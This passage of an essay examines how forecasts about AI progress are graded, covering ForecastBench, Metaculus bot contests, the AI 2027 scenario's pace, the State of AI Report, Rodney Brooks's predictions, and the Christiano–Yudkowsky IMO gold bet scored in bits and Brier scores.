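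Peer scores don't solve this. A fourth person who knows nothing could join the three who said 90, 60 and 30 per cent and enter their average, 60 per cent. Against those three, the copier would score +9.6 if the event happened and +27.6 if it didn't. Copying the mean forecast never scores worse than the copied forecasters do on average, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms.

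A grader can deal with copying by hiding the crowd's forecast, or by using it as the baseline. The second method has had an awkward result for AI forecasters. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions from prediction markets and shows the AI models the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on it in August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they had been shown, so they would have done better to copy it. None clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. (With 527 forecasters, about 13 would look clearly better than the price by luck alone if all of them merely equalled it.)

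The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argued that the best AI systems were now about as good as the best people. A month later Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and therefore has a stake in the answer, objected. Its *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices. It also complains that many "market questions" concern football or the weather rather than the novel situations its clients ask about. Both objections are good. They show that a score earned with access to market prices is weak evidence that the newest systems match superforecasters, but they don't show that those systems are worse.

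### Professionals against AI forecasters

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the copying problem by hiding its professionals' forecasts from the AI systems, or bots. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. With two teams, the peer score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened. A lead of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the outcome 22 per cent more probability than the bots did, for example 61 per cent when the bots gave 50.

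| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | 95% interval | Extra probability on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1 to 18.8 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 6.5 | 0.3% |

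The professionals were clearly better in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus calculated that equally good teams would produce a lead as large as theirs about once in 100,000 contests.

By contrast, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest lead of 0.26 points a *p*-value of 0.935, which means that equally good teams would finish at least that far apart 93.5 per cent of the time. This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, twelve times the lead. For a lead of 0.26 points to equal two standard errors, the contest would need about 600 times as many questions.

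The summer result is compatible with either the professionals or the bots being six points ahead, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they are equal. The result is strong evidence that the 20-point gap of 2025 has closed, but it does not show which group is now ahead. The change since spring, from 1.25 points to 0.26, is also far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.784).

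Other comparisons from the same summer look better for people. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so the choice of bots affects the result.

These contests cover many subjects, and a bot that is good at predicting elections or share prices may be no better than anyone else at predicting the next benchmark score. But AI forecasters could still be a useful baseline for predictions about AI milestones. A bot can answer the same fixed list of questions on the same day as a panel of experts, without seeing their answers, and repeat this every month. It has to answer before the outcomes are known, because a model tested on old questions may have learned the answers in training. Even then, a pundit with six graded predictions would have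 to beat the bot by a huge margin before anyone could tell skill from luck.

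## Grading scenarios and public predictions after the fact

Forecasting platforms store a probability for every forecast, but most public predictions about AI come without one. They appear in essays, interviews and stories about the future, and a grader has to pick out the claims later and decide how well each one did, usually already knowing what happened.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually well suited to grading after the fact. It describes step by step how AI might progress up to the end of 2027, and its authors included many figures so that they could check them later.

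### How fast reality followed the script

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo both helped write the scenario, so they chose and graded predictions they had helped make.

They estimated a "pace of progress" for each figure instead of marking it true or false. A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Take OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months later. OpenAI got there in October, after about six months, so the pace is roughly

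2.5 / 6 = 0.42

The authors' own figure was 0.44. Unlike a true-or-false grade, this gives some credit for being close.

The pace of a single item can change sharply, though. A private company's valuation changes mainly when it sells shares, so a grader who used the same $500 billion valuation on 31 December would have calculated a pace of 2.5/9, or 0.28. A few months later, higher valuations had brought the pace back to about 1.

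OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion the scenario predicted. The scenario also predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75 per cent. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent in August, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. But it had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, so some of the rise may come from the change of items. Dropping old items makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but the old misses should still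 count when judging how good the forecasters were.

### Which average, and which graph?

Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65 per cent by averaging the predictions within each category, such as computing power, and then combining the categories. Different ways of doing this gave 58 to 66 per cent. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84.

The gap arises because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. If all seven had a pace of 1, the other eight would have to average 0.53 to give an overall mean of 0.75. The authors preferred the category figure because they consider computing power a less central sign of AI progress. That reason is fair, and the choice lowered their own grade, but they gave the reason after seeing the results. They could have set the weights in April 2025.

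The choice matters because the authors use the pace to forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, a period they call the takeoff. Stretching the calendar from April 2025 gives these dates:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
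| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |

So two defensible averages of the same 15 numbers can put the end of the takeoff about a year and a half apart. (At 65 per cent, the authors moved the dates back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.)

The discrepancy was even larger for METR's coding time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The published curve of expected growth contained an error and didn't match the authors' model. Progress was 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model.

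The model's curve is the better guide to whether the reasoning was sound. A record of public predictions should use the published curve's 0.66, because that is what readers saw. Otherwise, forecasters could improve their scores by claiming an error in a graph after the results were known.

Graders can disagree even about the starting point. Lifland and Kokotajlo took 72 per cent as the score on SWE-bench Verified when they made their prediction, so AI had gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19 per cent. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, an outside assessment from 2025, started from about 65 per cent, the best score its author had found for March, so AI had gained 10 of 20 points, or half. Both assessments agree that AI missed the milestone by about ten points.

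"Uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software, got the worst grade. Its pace was 0.17, largely because the authors had revised their estimates of past uplift. As an invented example, suppose they believed in April 2025 that AI was speeding up research by 15 per cent, and predicted a steady rise to 45 per cent by the end of December. They later decide that the true figures were 5 and 20 per cent. Uplift grew by 15 points, half of what they predicted. But the scenario reached 20 per cent after a month and a half, whereas by the revised figures it took nine months, so the pace is 1.5/9, or 0.17.

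In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. The grade is harsh as a measure of how fast things moved, but the authors did get the starting level wrong, and a single number can't separate that error from an error about speed.

Outsiders reached different results. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in autumn 2025, six months after the scenario's publication, that progress was about one month behind it. That implies a pace of about 83 per cent of the scenario's. At 65 per cent, progress would have been two months behind.

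The authors also graded the story's descriptions of the world and judged most of them to be on pace, though these verdicts are less firm. One passage, about how companies train a model to follow written rules, was already true when the scenario came out, and the authors admit it was an easy prediction. One reader noticed that companies were releasing their best models much sooner after building them than the story implied, and the authors agreed that they had forgotten to mention it. Another objected that the scenario described models as "frequently" updated without defining the word, and gave the prediction a B or B minus.

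### A likely story is not a middling one

The scenario follows Kokotajlo's modal year, and the authors' medians were later, so a pace below 1 is not necessarily a failure. When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten suggested thinking of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means events should go more slowly than it describes about four times in five.

To grade the authors' central forecasts, you need the pace that their medians implied. Kokotajlo's median was then about a year later than the scenario. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after April 2025. A year's delay makes that 33 months, so the implied pace is 21/33, or 64 per cent, of the scenario's. A measured pace of 65 per cent is almost exactly what his median implied.

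Lifland was more cautious, with a median of 2030 for an AI that codes better than the best humans, which the scenario had in March 2027. Taking the middle of 2030, he expected progress at 23/63, or 37 per cent, of the scenario's pace. By the same measure, AI moved much faster in 2025 than he expected. Both calculations assume that progress stretches evenly, which neither author believes, but they show how the same grade can mean that one author's forecast was about right and another's was too slow.

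A scenario also combines many events. If a story has ten independent steps and each has an 80 per cent chance, the whole story has only an 11 per cent chance of coming true, even though about eight of the steps should happen. One wrong detail is therefore not a good reason to reject the story, and getting eight details out of ten right is no better than expected.

Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. He notes that the largest company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's real figure was about $65 billion. So far, though, the grades cover only the less controversial part of the scenario. Its most disputed claim is that progress will speed up enormously once AI takes over AI research in 2027, and someone who thinks that step impossible could have made the same forecasts for 2025. Lifland expects some evidence to distinguish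 the two views before the predicted speed-up, but he thinks it will need careful interpretation.

### When 48 per cent is a good score

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The following year's edition marks each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. The authors both choose and grade the predictions, but they publish a reason for each verdict so that readers can object.

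From 2018 to 2025 they made 69 predictions that they have since graded: 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The treatment of partials makes a large difference, especially in a single year:

| Partials count as | All 69 | Ten made in 2024 | Ten made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 48% | 50% | 20% |
| Half a hit | 57% | 60% | 45% |
| Hits | 67% | 70% | 70% |

The forecasters either had a very bad year or did exactly as well as the year before. Under the grading rules, a partial means the prediction was right in direction but failed a specific condition. Some verdicts listed in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* don't fit this definition. One partial went to a prediction that regulators would investigate a generative AI company over misuse in the 2024 US election, with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time." Another went to a prediction about the November 2026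 elections, which hadn't happened yet.

The authors also graded some hits generously. In 2021 they predicted that small models would match a score of 90.88 per cent on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. They accepted a model that scored 89.53 per cent with about a fifth of the parameters. They also predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. In the next edition they broadened this to "acquires or builds" and marked it as a hit, despite the report's rule against editing the original wording. Counting these two as misses would lower the strict hit rate to 45 per cent.

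But is 48 per cent good? The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong baseline, because most of their predictions are about unlikely events. Whether they are right depends on how likely the claims were beforehand. Suppose all 69 were independent and had the same chance of coming true:

| Chance of each claim | Expected hits | How 33 hits compares |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | Nearly six standard deviations better |
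| 50% | 34.5 | About as expected |
| 70% | 48 | Four standard deviations worse |

The top row shows remarkable skill at predicting which unlikely events will happen, while in the bottom row a reader would have done better by betting against the predictions.

The real list mixes safe and bold claims. One safe claim, from 2019, was that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the leader drove 1.45 million. A bolder one, from 2021, was that the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion within a year, and it reached about $165 billion. Nobody recorded how likely the claims looked at the time, so the hit rate isn't enough to judge the authors' skill. Asking a few outsiders for a probability on each claim before the outcomes are known would fix this with little effort.

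The authors also find that they predict industry better (75 per cent, with half credit) than geopolitics (38 per cent). That is plausible, but the comparison uses ten industry predictions and four geopolitical ones, and the gap is less than two standard errors.

Their analysis of the misses is more informative. Many of these predictions were right about the direction but too early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. This was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. They rightly accept the miss, since a deadline means little if a forecaster can still get credit three years later.

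### "No earlier than"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most have the form "NET 2028", meaning that something will happen no earlier than 2028. Others are marked "BY 2031", and a few are marked "NIML", for "not in my lifetime". Brooks chose the claims, grades them, and has never changed their original text.

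Brooks (2026) judges in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions "held up pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall. That is surprising, since many readers considered him a pessimist, and it exposes a weakness of "no earlier than" predictions. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Brooks now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", but expects to mark them as correct because nobody will have got there sooner. A list of such predictions can show that its author resisted hype, but not that he knew when anything would happen, unless each one is paired with a "BY" date.

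Brooks predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He counts large language models, which took off in 2023, as that next big thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. The timing fits his prediction, but language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader could say that what he described hasn't arrived.

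In the latest grading, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settles seven predictions before their dates. He declares, for example, that no robot will be giving elderly people physical help with several daily tasks before 2028, because nobody has reliably demonstrated even one such task. He is probably right, but a "no earlier than" claim can fail at any time up to its date, and grading it early means a late failure would not be counted.

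Brooks also has a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but not in the way people promised. His main example is Waymo, whose taxis have no driver but can get help from remote staff. For his prediction that driverless taxis won't reach 50 large US cities before 2028, he relaxes the definition to count Waymo, which makes the prediction less likely to come true. He also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He leaves that prediction open, though many Waymo passengers would say they have already used such a service. He explains his reasons at length, so readers can judge for themselves, but an independent grader might well have marked the prediction wrong.

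In 2025 he added five predictions for the following ten years that will be harder to grade. In one, he predicts that language models able to explain which data led to their outputs will be "key to non annoying/dangerous/stupid deployments". Nobody can grade that without first defining "annoying".

### On track, or just not wrong yet

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Two years later, an outside grader reviewed eight of its main predictions with help from an AI model, and judged three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

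The essay scores three out of four if "on track" counts as a hit, but it has almost no record if a claim counts only once its deadline has passed. The one miss is also provisional. The essay predicted that freely downloadable models would fade, and in mid-2026 the best of them were about three to six months behind the leading companies' models. A reader replied that the leaders still had a clear advantage, and the grader conceded that the margin wasn't huge.

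Two of the grader's rules are worth copying. He read each ambiguous claim as a careful reader would have in 2024, not in the way that was easiest to defend later. He also wrote down what would change his verdicts. For example, he would return his verdict on downloadable models to "open" if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row. He warned that concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so a scorecard tends to leave out strategic claims that may matter more.

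Todd judged the heads of AI companies even more loosely, finding them only a little too optimistic. He says you would have done pretty well by assuming that anything they predicted would happen in six months would take six to 18 months. On the scale used to grade *AI 2027*, that is a pace of 0.33 to 1. Amodei's claim about 90 per cent of code came true at a slower pace than most of that range.

Todd offers this as a rule of thumb and doesn't list the statements behind it. Company heads make many predictions, and people remember the ones that came spectacularly true or false. The rule would be more convincing if someone tested it on every dated claim from a fixed set of interviews. It would also need testing on predictions made after he published it in October 2026, because such a wide range is easy to fit to past predictions.

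It is better to make a vague prediction precise before its deadline. Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives an outsider's interpretation of that prediction, which includes AI that can carry out virtually all AI research without human help, and invites corrections. The post puts the chance at about 6 per cent. The Brier score for that forecast will be 0.004 if the prediction fails and 0.88 if it comes true. The post also credits Anthropic for making an official prediction.

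### Grading with the answers in view

A forecast can be sensible and still turn out wrong, so some graders ask how good it was given what people knew at the time. Before the 2016 US election, careful forecasters gave Donald Trump about a 25 per cent chance. Their Brier score was 0.56, while anyone who had called a Trump victory certain scored a perfect 0. A former professional gambler and trader argued that the careful forecasters had still done better, because the election was so close that a reasonable probability, even in hindsight, was between 20 and 40 per cent.

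The same critic went through Scott Alexander's predictions for 2019 in this way. Some of the criticisms didn't depend on the outcomes and could have been made the day Alexander wrote the predictions. For example, Bitcoin was trading at about $3,500, and Alexander gave it a 50 per cent chance of ending the year above $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of ending above $5,000. These odds put more probability between those two prices than above $5,000, which assumes far too little movement for something so volatile.

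Other criticisms were harder to separate from hindsight. Alexander had given Joe Biden and three other Democrats each a 20 per cent chance of leading the party's field. To the critic, writing in 2020 after Biden had beaten the others, that looked sloppy. Alexander replied that it wasn't clear in December 2018 whether Biden would run, that 20 per cent was above the market price, and that he had made money by betting on Biden. The critic conceded that he had missed this.

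Alexander agreed with most of the other criticisms but didn't know whether his agreement was good evidence that they were right. The critic might have shown him real mistakes, or people who know what happened may naturally agree with each other more than with someone who doesn't.

This is a serious objection, and it applies strongly to AI. After a system has solved a famous mathematics problem, the evidence that it was about to do so looks much clearer. The critic's best suggestion was to write down the reasons for a forecast when making it. A grader can then check whether the reasons held up, and can mark down a forecast that was right by accident. Market prices from the time also help, because nobody can revise them later.

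Hindsight also affects whose predictions people look up. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress on the hardest mathematics problems. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for the forecast. But if a hundred people each make a different, independent prediction that has a 1 per cent chance of coming true, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will be right and seem to have had unusual foresight. To judge any one forecaster, you would need to see their other predictions too.

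One review of past futurists tried to avoid the selection problem by taking its names from a Wikipedia list. All of them had poor records, so the reviewer had to pick good forecasters from memory for comparison, which reintroduced the problem.

### Reputations without scores

Some people have a reputation for foresight about AI but hardly any graded predictions. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, of taking advantage of such a reputation. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus users for slowly updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions", but hadn't published forecasts of his own that anyone could compare with theirs.

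Jotto999 compared this to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls. On this view, a real track record requires forecasts that are recorded in advance, clear enough for people to agree on whether they came true, stated as probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great track record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Yudkowsky defended himself by saying he had made a successful prediction. In April 2022, after the Metaculus forecast for an early form of general AI had moved about five years closer, he wondered aloud what the forecast would look like in three more years. He said his remark implied that the forecast would move again, and it did so within a month.

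Eli Tyre, another user, pointed out the problem with counting this. If the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten it anyway. The user artifex added that the prediction was too easy, because the Metaculus date moved so much that artifex saw an 80 per cent chance of it moving another five years closer within three years. Over the following months the date for general AI went from 2036 to 2043, then to 2038. Against a baseline of 80 per cent, even someone certain that the date would move closer would have improved their Brier score by only 0.04.

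Others tried to judge Yudkowsky by his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would take off. Hanson had expected AI to make use of Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing. Large language models seem to have proved him wrong. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky did better in the debate overall, but not on everything. Yudkowsky had argued that a small group might build an AI that took over the world, whereas AI projects had since come to cost billions of dollars. Zack Davis, who brought up the Cyc example, warned that judging whose worldview fits events better is too subjective to count as a track record.

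*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, also from 2022, assesses Yudkowsky's past predictions from the opposite direction. Its author had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists and come away with a worse impression of Yudkowsky's record than before. He later explained in a comment how he had found his examples, because the selection affects how much weight they deserve. A defender of Yudkowsky complained that Jotto999 had welcomed this post even though its examples weren't scored forecasts either. The complaint is fair, because informal predictions can count in someone's favour if they can count against them. In both cases, the reader needs to know how the examples were chosen.

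Some replies questioned whether numbers were the right test. The user adamShimi argued that a person may have good reasons to expect something but be unable to honestly turn them into a precise date. Jotto999 answered that someone who is very unsure can give a very wide range. That seems right, and a forecaster who really is unsure gives up little by doing so. But scored forecasts aren't the only evidence of good judgement, and by Jotto999's standard very few people in the AI debate would have any record at all.

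Kokotajlo said he, too, considered his forecasts about general AI better than the typical Metaculus forecast. He added that he couldn't prove it, because most of the questions about it wouldn't resolve for years, and that people who didn't know the field could reasonably trust Metaculus over him.

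## Bets between people who disagree

Yudkowsky had put at least one probability about AI on record before Jotto999 complained. In November 2021 he and Christiano were arguing about how abruptly AI would progress, and they looked for a disagreement about a specific event that they could settle within a few years. They chose an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students have four and a half hours to solve three hard problems on each of two days. Christiano gave this an 8 per cent chance by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. They staked credibility rather than money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote down the terms and said in advance how much each result should count.

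### What counts as gold

Christiano started much lower, at about 1 per cent for a win in 2024 and less than 4 per cent for a win by the end of 2025. He then went through ten past papers and judged how a very good theorem-proving program would do. Two looked possible, four tough but possible and four unlikely. He found he had underestimated how often four problems out of six are enough for gold, so he doubled his 2025 forecast to 8 per cent. He kept 4 per cent for the harder claim that AI would solve the hardest problem on a paper. He later said the revision was "not really about AI forecasting". Yudkowsky got his number by doubling a Metaculus forecast of about 8 per cent.

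The two men also described the event differently. Christiano wrote of a system built before a contest that could win gold in it under the time limits. Yudkowsky wrote of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", and suggested testing it on past problems the system hadn't seen. Days before the 2025 contest, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano went through the possible readings:

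- If the system had to exist before the contest, he stood by 8 per cent.
- If companies could attempt the 2025 paper until the end of the year, he would have said about 10 per cent.
- If any past paper counted, the probability would have been far higher, but he thought neither of them had meant that.

Both men also rejected a rule from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems, that required developers to release their system as open source before the first day of the olympiad. Yudkowsky stood by his 16 per cent only if that rule was dropped, because the rule might make the claim false even if an AI had the ability.

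Christiano's comment also set out how he would judge the result. The system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours and would get no partial credit. A company could grade its own proofs if its verdict was defensible. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one, although a hundred companies could each make one. He posted these rules more than three years after the bet, but before anyone had seen the problems.

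### Settling the bet

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Three former medallists graded each proof, according to the announcement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025). Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's answers but didn't check the system that produced them. Google's systems reached silver standard in 2024, but they took two to three days and needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language.

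The mathematician Terence Tao warned against taking such results at face value. If a team leader could submit only the best of six students' answers, or quietly withdraw after a bad day, a team that might miss bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold. Christiano's rules excluded submitting only the best of several answers, but outsiders had to trust the companies' word that they had followed the rules.

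Christiano accepted that an AI had won gold, and the linked Manifold market resolved yes. The market's rules required only that one of the two men acknowledge the result, but an acknowledgment is good evidence when it comes from the person who loses by it. Traders had been unsure what either man would say, and Manifold had already closed a version of the market with cash prizes because its criteria weren't good enough.

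Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls the outcome "not super clear cut", because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved problem 6. But Christiano had also given a separate probability for gold, and he lost on that forecast. His 4 per cent forecast for the hardest problem has an excellent Brier score of 0.0016, but it doesn't count in his favour against Yudkowsky, who never gave a number for that claim.

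Other bets on an AI winning IMO gold resolved differently after the same two announcements. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved no because neither winning system was available to the public. One trader pointed to a paper in which researchers had got gold-medal-standard answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model. The market's creator objected that the researchers had given the model hints.

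Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records a real-money contract with about $1 million in trades. The contract relied on the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund for publicly shared models, and neither would count a closed system. In the contract's last recorded trades, "yes" cost a tenth of a cent. The Grand Challenge was a poor basis for settling the contract anyway, since the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had called it "basically an inactive idea" in November 2024, according to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) also stayed open, with an estimate of August 2026.

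The wording may have affected prices before the contest. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that real-money markets stood near 30 per cent while Manifold stood near 70. Another suggested that the real-money markets required an open-source system. If so, the 40-point gap may have come from that requirement rather than from greater scepticism about AI among people betting real money.

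### One bit

A bit measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecaster over another. Divide the probability that the first gave to what happened by the probability that the second gave, and take the logarithm to base 2. For the gold medal, this is

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

If no AI had won gold by the deadline, the calculation would have been

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits for Christiano

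The gold medal doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. A failure would have multiplied the odds in Christiano's favour by only 1.1, because both men expected a failure.

Yudkowsky therefore won the bet even though he had thought the event unlikely. His forecast of 16 per cent gives him a Brier score of 0.71, against 0.85 for Christiano. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament gave olympiad gold a similar or lower probability. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score only 30 per cent on the much easier MATH test by July 2025.

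The size of the credit depends on which of Christiano's numbers you use:

| Christiano's probability | What it referred to | Credit to Yudkowsky for a gold | Credit to Christiano for no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | First estimate, by the end of 2025 | 2 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 8% | System built before the contest | 1 bit | 0.13 bits |
| 10% | Attempts allowed until December 2025 | 0.68 bits | 0.10 bits |

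Yudkowsky's "at least 16 per cent" causes a similar problem, because scoring requires an exact probability. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure and then treated it as exactly 16. Had Yudkowsky said 30, as one reader did, he would have gained 1.9 bits from the gold but lost 0.39 bits from a failure. A forecaster who could choose the number after the result was known could claim the larger gain without having risked the larger loss.

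Another reader thought even one bit was far too much, and would have trusted Yudkowsky only 1.05 times as much after a win. Christiano largely agreed. The calculation compares one number from each man, reached after at most a few hours' thought, and either number could poorly reflect that man's general view of AI. Christiano moved the advice about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote.

Neither man could have expected to learn much from the bet. By each man's own probabilities, Christiano's expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits, and Yudkowsky's was about 0.05. Each would need 20 to 25 independent bets like this one to expect a lead of one bit.

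### From a medal to the speed of AI progress

The argument behind the bet was about how sudden the takeoff to superintelligence would be. Yudkowsky thought that AI could leap ahead with little warning, while Christiano expected smoother progress, with huge economic growth along the way. Christiano said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. That treats a gold as about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff will be sudden. To be consistent, he should also have planned to go down to about 28 per cent if nobody won gold, since

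0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 28.3% = 30%

His caveats suggest the move to 50 was too large. The bet tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, so the bet couldn't test whether trends continue. Companies had spent little on theorem proving, so a jump there is weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, well-funded areas. He also thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

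Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution: the 2025 exam was unusually easy apart from one very hard problem. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The five problems the systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other exam since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May 2025, and its AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The gold therefore required nothing harder than AI had already done, and the sixth problem was so hard that a system could have improved somewhat and still failed to solve it.

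Epoch AI does credit the systems with greater reliability, because they wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission for each problem. Mowshowitz was more impressed by the method. Both companies used language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language, and a few months earlier the leading public models had scored below 5 per cent on the US olympiad. The two readings are compatible, since problems like these weren't new to AI as a whole, but solving all five with a language model was an advance on such models' results that spring.

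The easy paper means that luck played a part in the bet's result. Christiano had estimated that solving only the kinds of problem he thought AI might manage would be enough for gold in 10 to 20 per cent of years. That implies a 27 to 49 per cent chance of at least one such year among the three qualifying contests, from 2023 to 2025. He was right that hard combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, would defeat a language model. But he had expected any gold to come from a more traditional theorem prover in a year when four problems were enough, and language models won it in a year that required five.

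### What the odds reveal

The stakes in an ordinary money bet show what each side believes, but only roughly. Someone who risks *a* dollars to win *b* dollars if an event happens expects to profit when its probability is above

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The stakes of a bet set a dividing line. The person betting that an event will happen expects to profit if they put its probability above that line, and the person on the other side expects to profit if they put it below. A reader worked out how Christiano and Yudkowsky could have staked Manifold's play money. If each began with 1,000 units, Yudkowsky could have risked 37 to win 333, which sets the dividing line at 10 per cent. By their own probabilities, Yudkowsky would have expected to gain about 22 units and Christiano about 7, so both had a reason to accept. Someone who saw only the stakes could tell that Yudkowsky's probability was above 10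 per cent, but not whether it was 11 or 99.

A bet at even odds breaks even at a probability of 50 per cent. In early 2023 a forecaster bet Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's research institute, $500 at even odds that AI would win olympiad gold by 2026. They used terms close to those of the Metaculus question but dropped the open-source requirement, and Mowshowitz agreed to decide the outcome if they couldn't. The results of July 2025 met those terms. Naming an adjudicator gave them a way to settle any dispute over the terms, which Christiano and Yudkowsky lacked.

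However, the Vassar bet can't be converted into bits, because it doesn't show how confident each side was. The result carries 0.06 bits if the winner gave the outcome a 51 per cent chance and Vassar gave it 49, but 3.2 bits if they gave it 90 and 10. To reveal more, a bettor has to offer longer odds or also state a probability. Mikhail Samin, for example, said he had bet in 2023 on a more than 70 per cent chance that AI would win gold by 2027.

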